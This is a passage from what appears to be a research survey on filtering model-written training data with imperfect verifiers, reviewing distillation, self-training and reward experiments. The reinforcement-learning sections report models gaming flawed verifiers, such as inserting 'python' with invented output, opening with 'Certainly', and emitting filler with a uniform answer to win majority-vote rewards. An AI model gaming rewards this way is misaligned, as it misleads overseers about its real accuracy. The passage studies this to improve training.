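| Training data | Traces | AIME accuracy | Mean proof score (out of 7) | Proofs scoring 6 or more, out of 1,440 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
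| Unaided, no filter | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Unaided, correct only | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| Correct unaided and hinted | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| The same without defective traces | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |

Discarding the failed attempts changed the results little, even though it removed more than two thirds of the data. Repairing them helped more. Compared with training on the unfiltered data, training on the repaired data raised the AIME score by 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 6.9) and doubled the number of high-scoring proofs. It also gave a higher mean proof score than training on only the correct attempts, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

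The difference between the last two rows comes from another kind of filter. Mahdavi and colleagues removed 121 traces that their own system had damaged, mostly by shortening them badly. Accuracy on AIME rose by 2.9 points, but the mean proof score fell slightly. Removing a small number of traces with a known defect discards much less data than removing every failed attempt, and it doesn't target problems that the generator rarely solves.

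Splicing needs a reference solution for every problem, many calls to a strong tutor, and a generator whose traces can be cut and resumed. Even the strongest hints left 370 problems unsolved, so the hardest problems still dropped out of the data. Including traces with too much help also hurt the trained model. When Mahdavi and colleagues removed a further 219 traces in which the generator had received the strongest hints without making progress, the model finished 927 of 1,440 proof attempts on its own, up from 820. They didn't test a weaker tutor, so some of the gain from splicing may come from Gemini's knowledge rather than from keeping hard problems in the data.

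## Experiments comparing filtered and unfiltered training data

Filtering can remove hard problems and useful wrong solutions, but it may still be worthwhile if the remaining data train a better model. Experiments comparing filtered and unfiltered training data have given conflicting results, partly because they differ in which model wrote the solutions, what checked them, and how much data each trained model received.

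### Checking a stronger model's answers

In one of the most detailed comparisons, Guha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 16 answers per question, or 63,200 in each of three subjects. The questions were fairly hard, because an earlier step had selected those that a language model rated as difficult or gave the longest answers to.

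One filter used GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary verifier, to judge whether each answer was correct without seeing a reference answer. Another used GPT-4o-mini to pick out the answers that agreed with the most common one for the same question. Other filters ignored correctness and kept, for example, the eight shortest or eight longest answers to each question. The table shows average scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. Each column is for a model trained on one subject, and every row except the first uses 31,600 answers.

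| Training answers | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Judged correct by GPT-4o-mini | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |
| Agreeing with the most common answer | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| Shortest half | 41.1 | 42.0 | 36.2 |
| Longest half | 40.5 | 41.0 | 37.5 |

Training on every answer beat training on only the answers GPT-4o-mini selected, by 1.5 to 2.7 points across the three subjects. Compared with training on a random set of the same size, training on the selected answers scored 1.6 points lower in mathematics and 0.9 points lower in science, but 0.9 points higher in programming.

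The gain in programming may be due to chance. The shortest and longest halves of the programming data both did better than a random half. A random half is a mixture of the two, so it would normally score between them, as it did in science. If the random half happened to score low in its training run, every filter would look better than it was. The reported standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points don't rule this out, because they cover repeated tests of one trained model, not the variation between training runs.

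Training on the answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct gave a score of 61.4% on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.8% for training on a random subset of the answers. The same filter raised the science score from 46.7% to 48.3%. The agreement filter also lowered the mathematics score and raised the science score.

GPT-4o-mini is a much weaker solver than DeepSeek-R1, so it may have misclassified many of the answers. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether it filtered poorly, or filtered well but correctness made little difference to training. Measuring t and f on a sample of the answers would help distinguish these explanations.

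### The same check with two sizes of student

An earlier dataset from the same project, OpenThoughts-114K, contains about 114,000 DeepSeek-R1 answers, mostly in mathematics. Its developers verified the mathematics, programming and puzzle answers, but not the 4,000 science answers. Guha and colleagues later trained models of two sizes on the verified dataset and on an unverified version.

| Student | Training data | Programming | Mathematics | Science | Average |
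|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Unverified | 24.2 | 64.6 | 46.9 | 45.0 |
| 7 billion parameters | Verified | 21.8 | 62.0 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| 32 billion parameters | Unverified | 43.8 | 81.4 | 60.5 | 62.1 |
| 32 billion parameters | Verified | 45.8 | 83.7 | 63.7 | 64.5 |

Verifying the training data lowered the smaller model's average score by 3.1 points and raised the larger model's by 2.4. This may be because a small model still benefits from more examples of long reasoning, even flawed ones, while a large model benefits more from accuracy. The unverified dataset presumably includes the rejected answers, which would make it larger.

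The science scores make this explanation less convincing. They changed more than the others, falling by 5.0 points for the small model and rising by 3.2 for the large one, although nobody had filtered the science answers. Filtering the other subjects may have affected science indirectly, or the scores may have varied by chance between training runs. Training several times on each dataset would show how much of the difference is noise.

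The choice of answer checker also made a large difference. Filtering with a language-model judge left 114,000 examples, while filtering with Math-Verify, the rule-based checker that often rejects correct answers because of their formatting, left 83,000. The next table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved by models trained on each set, as graded by two checkers at test time.

| Checker used to filter the training data | Score by the benchmark's default checker | Score by Math-Verify |
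|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge (114,000 examples) | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| Math-Verify (83,000 examples) | 55.0 | 82.2 |

The second model's score differs by 27 points depending on which checker marks its answers, so part of the apparent damage from filtering comes from how the model writes its answers. With Math-Verify marking both models, the gap on MATH-500 is 7 points. On AIME 2025 the gap is 21.3 points (44.0% against 22.7%). The experiment doesn't separate the effect of losing 31,000 examples from the effect of which examples the checker removed.

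Removing proof questions, which an answer checker can't judge, didn't help either. The small model's average fell from 41.9 to 39.4, mostly because of a drop in programming, where the score after removal had a standard error of 2.9 points. The result is therefore weak evidence that proofs are useful training data.

Guha and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write unit tests to filter a set of 45,000 programming answers. It wrote a test for each answer that contained Python code. They discarded the answers that failed and kept all those without Python. A model trained on 16,000 of the remaining examples scored lower on all three programming benchmarks than one trained on 16,000 unfiltered examples. On LiveCodeBench, the scores were 36.0% with filtering and 38.5% without.

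The mix of examples might explain this loss, though dataset size can't. Only Python answers could fail the filter, so the filtered set probably contained fewer of them. It may also have contained fewer hard problems, as happened when Gureja and colleagues used strict test thresholds.

### Tests on command-line tasks

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-Universe*, compared filtered and unfiltered records of a model working on files through the command line. Qwen3.7-Max wrote both the solutions and the tests, and the filter accepted a solution only if it passed every test. Some tasks involved one software project. In harder tasks, the model had to study a feature in one project and reproduce it in another. The filter accepted 72% of the solutions to one-project tasks and 49% of those to two-project tasks.

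Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B on each set and tested it six times on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The last column shows the reported spread across these runs.

| Training data | Solutions | Score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 46.2 | 3.9 |
| One project, unfiltered | 35,100 | 56.0 | 3.3 |
| One project, filtered | 25,400 | 56.4 | 2.6 |
| Two projects, unfiltered | 7,100 | 53.2 | 2.1 |
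| Two projects, filtered | 3,500 | 55.4 | 2.7 |

If the spreads are standard deviations, the 0.4-point difference on one-project tasks has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it is not evidence of an effect. The 2.2-point difference on two-project tasks, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, suggests an effect but could still be due to chance, especially since the six runs don't include any variation from training.

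Filtering still has a practical advantage here, because the filtered sets gave at least equal scores with less training. The student made two passes over each set, so halving the number of solutions roughly halved the training computation. However, the developer must generate just as many solutions as without filtering, and must also write and run the tests.

Another of the paper's experiments allows a rough estimate of how a random set of the same size would have scored. Training on about 17,600 one-project solutions gave a score of 53.2, and doubling the set with solutions from new projects raised it to 56.0, the score of the full unfiltered set. Interpolating between these results suggests about 54.7 for 25,400 unfiltered solutions. The filtered set of that size scored 56.4, so the choice of which solutions to discard may have made up for the smaller set, though this advantage is also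 well within the noise.

Wu and colleagues used a verifier to prompt repairs in tasks with several rounds of requests. When a solution failed, a second model playing the user described what had gone wrong, and the first model tried again. The training data kept both the failed attempt and the repair, and 70% of the sessions included such a recovery. The same number of training examples produced without this feedback gave slightly worse results on a benchmark of long programming sessions. The verifier helped by leading to better solutions, even though it didn't remove all the bad ones.

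### Models trained on their own solutions

In the experiments described so far, a stronger model wrote the solutions. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026), Qwen3-4B instead wrote solutions, judged them and trained on the ones it accepted, without reference answers or outside tools. The questions came from the OpenThoughts project.

The verifier had three stages. In the first, the model predicted the question from the solution alone and compared its prediction with the real question. The second checked for factual and logical errors, and the third checked whether the solution was complete and correct. Each stage ran several times, and a single rejection eliminated the solution. If several solutions to a question passed, the training set included only the first.

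The table shows results with the filter at two settings. The stricter setting used eight candidates per question and five runs of each stage, while the other used one candidate and three runs. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. The LiveCodeBench columns cover problems from two periods.

| Training data | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA | HLE | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
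|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.3 | 39.3 | 50.8 | 8.5 | 45.1 | 37.5 |
| Unfiltered | 62.3 | 41.0 | 56.1 | 9.7 | 43.0 | 36.4 |
| One candidate, three checks | 63.7 | 42.0 | 56.9 | 10.0 | 49.3 | 41.4 |
| Eight candidates, five checks | 69.3 | 46.0 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 41.9 |

Unfiltered solutions hurt the model only in programming. They improved it in mathematics and science, though by less than the strictly filtered data did. Even the unfiltered set excluded incomplete solutions, and Lee and Liang used separate benchmarks to choose the best checkpoint from each training run. Both steps may have contributed to the improvement.

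Programming gives the clearest evidence for filtering. All nine filter settings beat the unfiltered data on average over the two LiveCodeBench sets. With only one candidate per question, the filter could remove solutions but not replace them, so a larger supply of solutions doesn't explain the gain of 5 to 6 points.

It is less clear why unfiltered data hurt. The programming set started with 9,168 questions, compared with 53,125 in mathematics. Since training lasted the same number of steps, it would have repeated each wrong program more often than each wrong mathematics solution. Unfiltered programs don't always do harm, however. Lee and Liang cite *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), in which Ruixiang Zhang and colleagues improved a model's programming by training it on its own unfiltered output.

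In science, five of the nine filter settings produced training sets that did worse than the unfiltered set on average across the two test benchmarks. The setting that did best on the science validation benchmarks, four candidates and one check per stage, did worst of the nine on the test benchmarks. A developer who chose a setting by its validation score would therefore have done better without the filter.

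In mathematics, filtered data outperformed unfiltered data in eight of the nine settings. The exception used one candidate and five checks per stage, which Lee and Liang suggest left too few solutions. The largest gain is also uncertain because each competition has only 30 problems. With eight candidates, going from three checks per stage to five raised the AIME score from 61.0% to 69.3% but the HMMT score only from 45.7% to 46.0%.

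When Lee and Liang trained on every accepted solution instead of one per question, the average gain on the two mathematics tests fell from 8.4 points to 4.9. The drop may be another effect of the shift towards easy problems. A simpler verifier that checked only whether a solution was correct also gave a gain of 4.9 points, about twice the gain from unfiltered data.

### Agreement as a filter in mazes and multiplication

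The verifier in such experiments does not have to examine the solutions. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a small model (14 million parameters) to find the shortest path through a maze. It first learned from 5 million correct examples with paths of up to nine steps. It then generated solutions to mazes with slightly longer paths, trained on those solutions, and repeated the process with progressively longer paths.

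Without filtering, wrong paths accumulated in the training data and the model's accuracy collapsed. Lee and colleagues prevented this by training three copies of the model separately and keeping a path only if all three agreed on it. With this filter, the models learned to solve mazes with paths of up to 30 steps.

One maze experiment compared the agreement filter with a program that checked whether every step in a path followed a real connection and whether the path ended in the right place. This program is an almost perfect verifier, although it would accept a path that doubled back on itself. The two filters worked about equally well. Checking only the steps worked much better than checking only the endpoint, since a path can reach the right endpoint by jumping between unconnected places.

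Agreement is a strong test here because each maze has only one shortest path. It is also a strong test for multiplication. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, five separately trained models were right 31% of the time on average, but answers that at least four of the five agreed on were right 93.3% of the time. By the odds formula, this is equivalent to a verifier with t/f of about 31.

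These answers come from copies of the model trained from different random starting points, unlike the samples in an ordinary majority vote, so the copies may make different mistakes. But the filter multiplies the compute needed for training, which is a serious drawback for a large model, though it matters little for a tiny one.

Some easier tasks needed no filter. A model trained to copy strings of up to 10 digits learned to copy strings of more than 120 by training on its own unfiltered output. Addition also worked without a filter when the digits were in reverse order, which lets the model start with the units and carry as it goes. In the normal order, accuracy fell after a few rounds, but discarding unusually short answers was enough to prevent this. That filter worked without checking any sums because the model's most common mistake was to leave out digits.

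### How many wrong solutions training can tolerate

These experiments do not show how many wrong solutions a training set can contain before they do harm. Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMathInstruct-2*, tested this by removing suspect solutions from one training set and adding wrong ones to others. Llama-3.1-405B wrote solutions to about 6,500 problems from MATH, and the student was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Scores on 1,000 held-out validation problems are averages over four training runs.

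The removal experiment started with 128,000 solutions that had already passed an answer check, so the filters were meant to remove solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. Two filters used the 405-billion-parameter model as a judge, with different prompts, and two used scores from a reward model. They removed 6% to 12% of the solutions. The student model scored 43.6% without these filters and between 43.0% and 43.8% with them. When Toshniwal and colleagues read 20 of the flagged solutions, only about 60% were wrong.

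The lack of improvement could therefore mean that the flawed solutions did little harm, or that the filters missed too many of them and discarded too many good ones. Adding known errors to the training set avoids this ambiguity. One version of the experiment added solutions with wrong final answers, and another added correct solutions attached to the wrong questions. The share of added solutions in the training set ranged from 10% to 80%.

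With 256,000 or more examples, a training set with 20% wrong solutions gave almost the same accuracy as a clean one. The student model still did well when 40% of the solutions were mismatched. A filter that removes a few per cent of such a dataset can therefore improve accuracy only slightly, even if it makes no mistakes.

The kind of errors in the training data seems to matter, as well as how many there are. A solution to an unrelated problem may do less harm because it contains no consistent mistake for the model to learn. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues added errors to their addition data, realistic mistakes, such as a missing digit or one that was off by 1, did more damage than random numbers of the right length. A verifier that catches only nonsense would therefore leave the more harmful errors in the training data.

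Some of Lee and colleagues' addition models scored below 98% on numbers one digit longer than those in their training data. When these models trained on their own answers, they performed worse with more distinct examples, even though the total amount of training stayed the same. Repeating a small set of mistakes seems to have harmed them less than seeing many different ones.

For questions without reference answers, Toshniwal and colleagues still used a filter. They generated about half a million new questions, sampled 32 solutions to each and treated the most common answer as correct. The tolerance experiments suggest that occasional mistakes in these labels would do little harm, but the researchers didn't compare this filter with keeping all 32 solutions.

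### Why the results differ

The table lists the main comparisons. The last column shows the change in score, in percentage points, between training without the filter and training with it.

| Solutions | Filter | Size of filtered set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics by DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o-mini | Same as baseline | −1.6 |
| Programming by DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o-mini | Same as baseline | +0.9 |
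| OpenThoughts-114K, 7-billion student | Reference answers, tests and a model judge | Probably smaller | −3.1 |
| OpenThoughts-114K, 32-billion student | Reference answers, tests and a model judge | Probably smaller | +2.4 |
| One-project tasks by Qwen3.7-Max | Model-written tests | 28% smaller | +0.4 |
| Two-project tasks by Qwen3.7-Max | Model-written tests | 51% smaller | +2.2 |
| Programs by the student itself | Three-stage self-check, one candidate | Probably smaller | +5.7 |
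| Mathematics by Llama-3.1-405B | Checks for flawed reasoning | 6% to 12% smaller | −0.6 to +0.2 |

The largest gain came from filtering the student's own work. A strong teacher makes fewer mistakes, and its failed attempts may still contain better reasoning than the student could produce. Results on command-line tasks partly support this. Training Qwen3.5-27B on unfiltered recordings of the original agents lowered its average score from 47.0 to 36.7, whereas training it on unfiltered new solutions by Qwen3.7-Max to tasks recovered from those recordings raised it to 52.1. Whether unfiltered data help can therefore depend heavily on which model wrote them.

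A strong teacher keeps its advantage even when solutions are filtered for correct answers. Toshniwal and colleagues trained a student on either the 405-billion-parameter model's solutions or its own, keeping only those with correct answers and matching the number of solutions for each problem. The student reached 37.9% with the teacher's solutions and 30.1% with its own. They suspect that more of the student's correct answers came from wrong reasoning. None of these comparisons measured the effect of the same filter on a weak and a strong teacher's solutions to the same problems, so they don't show how much more filtering a weak teacher's data need.

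The share of wrong solutions probably explains part of the pattern. Filtering had no clear effect when it removed up to 12% of the mathematics solutions or 28% of the solutions to one-project command-line tasks, and it may have helped when it removed 51% of the solutions to two-project ones. But the two sets of command-line tasks also differed in size and difficulty, and a rejected solution isn't always wrong. Only the experiments with added errors varied the share of wrong solutions while keeping the problems much the same.

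The evidence on student size comes mainly from the OpenThoughts-114K comparison, where filtering had opposite effects on the two students. Lee and Liang also trained models with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters on filtered data and found gains for both. They compared these models only with their original versions, so the results don't show whether the filter is more useful for larger students.

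The apparent benefit of filtering can also depend on the baseline. When GPT-4o-mini checked the programming answers, training on the filtered set scored 0.9 points higher than training on a random set of equal size, but 1.5 points lower than training on the full set. Ho and colleagues found the same pattern with questions about dates. The Hint Tuning study did not include a random set of equal size.

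Filtered and unfiltered datasets are harder to match by computation than by size. Lee and Liang's strictest setting can use 168 model calls per question, 8 to write solutions and 160 to check them, while an unfiltered solution takes one. A developer could instead use that computation to write solutions to many more questions. This might work better, since Toshniwal and colleagues gained 10.5 points by spreading 256,000 solutions over 6,500 problems instead of 1,000.

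These experiments isolate difficulty less well than any other factor. Filtering seemed to help more on two-project tasks than on one-project tasks, and it was necessary for mazes but not for copying. But harder problems also lead to more wrong solutions, so either the difficulty itself or the larger share of wrong solutions could explain these results. Adding wrong solutions to a set of hard problems in controlled amounts would separate the two effects. Toshniwal and colleagues ran this kind of test only on MATH problems, where their teacher model made too few mistakes to supply enough wrong solutions for the largest dataset. At most 80% of the solutions in their training sets were wrong, compared with 95% of the solutions from a generator with a 5% solve rate.

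## Repeated training rounds and reinforcement learning

When a developer filters a training set once, the verifier's mistakes leave a fixed number of wrong solutions in it. If the trained model then writes the solutions for another round, the mistakes can build up, because each round makes the model more likely to write solutions the verifier accepts, including wrong ones.

If the model learns to reproduce its filtered data exactly, each round multiplies the odds of a correct solution by t/f. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, a solve rate of 5% rises to 17% after one round, 46% after two and 93% after four. A filter that looks weak on a hard problem after one round can therefore have a large effect after several, as long as t and f stay the same.

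They won't stay the same if some wrong solutions pass more easily than others. Suppose 1% of the original samples contain a mistake that the verifier always misses, while the other wrong solutions still pass 20% of the time. The average f is 0.21, almost the same as before, but the outcome is very different.

| Rounds | Correct | Wrong, always accepted | Other wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 94% |
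| 1 | 17% | 4% | 79% |
| 2 | 40% | 13% | 47% |
| 4 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| 20 | 5% | 95% | 0% |

Accuracy peaks after four rounds and falls back to 5% after 20. The verifier accepts every solution with the mistake it misses but rejects a fifth of the correct solutions, so solutions with that mistake eventually outnumber correct ones.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for linear regression, where a model estimates coefficients from data. The verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients and accepts only data points that roughly fit it. At first, filtering can improve the model by removing noise. After many rounds, though, the model's coefficients converge to the verifier's, whether or not those are right, and a stricter verifier only speeds this up. An image generator that started from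 500 handwritten digits behaved similarly over 40 rounds. With a strong verifier, it improved quickly and then levelled off. With weak verifiers, it levelled off early or got worse, and without a filter it deteriorated badly.

### Checking each step of the reasoning

An answer checker accepts solutions that reach the correct answer through invalid reasoning, and repeated training could make such reasoning more common. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) tested a stricter step filter on GSM8K. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions to every training problem and trained on those that passed the filter. The filter checked the final answer, recalculated the arithmetic, looked for quantities that changed value without explanation, and rejected impossible results such as a negative number of people. In the first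 round, it discarded about 34% of the solutions with correct answers.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. Before training, the model scored 80.5 on GSM8K and 45.5 on MATH-500.

| Filter | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 3 | GSM8K, round 5 | MATH-500, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 78.1 | 73.2 | 41.4 |
| Agreement with majority vote | 84.0 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 48.0 |
| Correct answer | 84.8 | 86.6 | 85.8 | 46.2 |
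| Correct answer and valid steps | 84.2 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 51.2 |

After one round, the step filter was slightly behind the answer check. It did better only in later rounds, so a single-round comparison would not have shown its advantage. Dataset size is unlikely to explain that advantage, because the step filter had a third less data in the first round.

The comparison with no filter is less fair. The unfiltered set contained one random solution per problem, or 7,473 in the first round, while the answer check kept 46,836. Some of the decline without a filter may therefore come from having less data. Zhang also limited test answers to 2,048 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, so some of the gains may come from learning to finish within the limit.

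GSM8K is also an easy case for both the generator and the filter. In the first round, 78% of the model's solutions were correct, and most of the reasoning was simple arithmetic that software can recalculate. The improvement on MATH-500 was smaller in geometry and combinatorics, where arithmetic checks catch fewer errors.

### The verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the generator learns from rejections as well as acceptances. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of solutions to one problem and gives each a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. It then makes solutions with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If the verifier gives every solution the same verdict, the group provides no training signal.

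Suppose the verifier's errors are random, so that whether it accepts a solution depends only on chance and on whether the solution is correct. A correct solution earns t on average, a wrong one earns f, and the average over all samples is pt + (1 − p)f. Relative to that average,

correct solutions earn (1 − p)(t − f), and

wrong solutions earn −p(t − f).

A perfect verifier would give 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply both values by J = t − f, which statisticians call Youden's index. The table shows the result for a problem with a solve rate of p = 0.25.

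| t | f | J | Average reward | Correct solutions, relative to average | Wrong solutions, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.35 | +0.45 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.475 | −0.075 | +0.025 |

With J = 0.6, training still favours correct solutions, but the signal is 60% as strong. With J = −0.1, it favours wrong ones.

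GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which makes random errors more costly on hard problems. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a formula for how fast the solve rate changes. In its simplest form, the speed is proportional to

J × p²(1 − p)² / σ.

The next table applies the formula to a perfect verifier and to one with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2.

| Solve rate p | Speed with a perfect verifier, compared with p = 0.5 | Speed with the imperfect verifier, compared with a perfect one at the same p |
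|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 54% |
| 0.05 | 8% | 31% |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 15% |

When correct solutions are rare, a perfect verifier gives almost every solution a reward of zero, so the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is small and dividing by it amplifies the occasional success. False positives keep σ large, which removes most of that amplification.

If J is positive, the theory still predicts that the solve rate will eventually approach 100%. Random errors affect how long this takes but not the final solve rate. If J is negative, the solve rate falls towards zero. A problem that the generator never solves stays unsolved whatever the verifier does, because there is no correct solution to reward.

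Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program's tests and then flipped some verdicts at random. Each row of the table averages five training runs. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| t | f | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
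| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J correctly predicted whether the model would improve. When J was 0.3, a verifier with only false negatives gave a better result than one with only false positives. This matches the formula, which predicts that learning is about 2.3 times as fast with the first verifier at a solve rate of 12.8%.

The experiment doesn't show that training with noisier rewards reaches the same final accuracy as training with cleaner ones, because it stopped after 1,410 steps, when the models with noisier rewards were still behind. It also left out a common penalty for moving too far from the original model. With that penalty, the theory predicts a lower final accuracy when the verifier makes random errors.

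### Errors that the generator can exploit

A generator can learn to trigger a verifier error that depends on something in its output, but not one that occurs at random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with an exact answer checker and added one artificial rule at a time, such as accepting any solution that contains the word "python". The table shows the percentage of test problems that two models solved after training.

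| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects a common way of formatting formulas | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
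| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

In the "Certainly" experiment, the model learned to begin with that word and then mostly did the sum correctly. Once nearly every solution earned a reward, the model had little left to learn from, and its accuracy levelled off. In the "python" experiment, the model began writing code it couldn't run and making up the output.

J doesn't predict the collapse. The "python" verifier still accepted every correct answer, so t was 1 and J could never be negative. In the simple theory, accuracy can't fall unless J is negative. But each training step changes many solutions at once, and rewarding Python-style answers makes the model write them even for sums it could have done correctly.

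To predict which patterns are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues measured how often each one appeared before training and whether solutions containing it were better or worse than average. Frequent patterns that correlated with wrong answers tended to cause collapse. For example, when the verifier accepted any solution containing "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. The phrase "let me verify" also correlated with wrong answers, but it was rarer and faded from the model's output without doing harm.

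Training could go badly even when the verifier's false-positive rate was low at the start. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided rule seems to have pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

Systematic false negatives did less damage because the generator could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects every correct answer to a type of problem, the generator can't avoid the rejections, so those problems provide no signal.

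A model can also exploit agreement among its samples when that agreement is the reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching the majority answer among 32 of its own solutions. At first, the model improved about as fast as one trained with the correct answers. On the hardest of three training sets, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees agreement.

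### Why hard problems may be more exposed

Verifier errors on real problems also follow patterns. Xin found that answer checkers fail on particular forms of answer. Verifiers without an answer key often err because of mistakes in their own solutions. Gupta and Joshi quote figures for one such verifier, which rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter.

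False positives also receive a larger share of the reward on hard problems. With p = 0.05, t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, 83% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If the wrong solutions share a feature, training will reinforce it.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) simulated training with a fixed verifier. The results depended heavily on the share of accepted solutions that were wrong at the start. When that share was 10%, training increased both the reward and the true accuracy. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

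They then trained a half-billion-parameter language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits and wrong earlier ones. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

The training record alone can't reveal such a failure, because the samples, rewards and updates would have looked exactly the same if all the accepted answers had been correct. Moya and colleagues therefore added true labels for a quarter of the accepted answers and used them to correct the training updates, which raised final accuracy to 95.2%. Egashira and colleagues had more limited success with occasional exact checks. A check every ten steps mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but preventing collapse took one every second step.

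None of this proves that hard problems cause exploitable errors. Egashira and colleagues used an arithmetic task that both models could learn well, and Moya and colleagues put the misleading hints in the prompts. The figures for real verifiers come from fixed sets of solutions, not from training runs, so they show that errors depend on difficulty and answer type, but not that a generator would find and exploit those errors.

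### When imperfect rewards do little harm

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey of 58 studies that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final score if training stops early. In one of the studies, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. J is still 0.4 at that rate, so a positive J doesn't guarantee stable training.

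Errors with a pattern can also be harmless if the generator can't exploit them. In another study from the survey, weak unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. False positives didn't become more common over 800 steps. Wrong answer keys can do more harm. When researchers put the model's own wrong answers in the key, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the key wrong and by 9.8 points with all of it wrong.

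This evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve even with meaningless rewards. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards gained little or got worse. Random rewards are therefore a useful no-verifier baseline for reinforcement learning. Without that baseline, researchers can credit the verifier with an improvement that random rewards would also have produced.

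Cheap verifiers have also worked well for open-ended questions, where the reward is a score on a list of criteria (a rubric). In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), language models graded answers to medical, legal and financial questions, and Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters trained on the grades. Three expensive frontier models then judged the results. On average, models trained with Gemma 4 26B as the verifier scored 1 point below those trained with the best verifier in each comparison. Grading with Gemma cost 98.8% less than grading with the frontier judges.

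A verifier's agreement with the frontier judges didn't reliably predict how well it would work in training. GPT-oss-20B agreed with them more often than Grok 4.20 did, but on one medical test the model trained with GPT-oss-20B scored 37%, while the one trained with Grok scored 46%. Very weak verifiers and self-grading both did real harm. When Qwen3-8B graded its own answers, it ended up worse than before training, although its agreement with the frontier judges was fairly high.

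These results don't carry over easily to hard mathematics. A rubric gives partial credit, so even weak answers to a difficult question can earn different rewards, whereas an answer checker gives every wrong solution zero. Plesner and colleagues singled out Gemma after seeing the training results and never trained with the frontier judges, so the study doesn't show that training with Gemma works as well as training with a frontier judge.

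### Whether training reaches problems the model rarely solves

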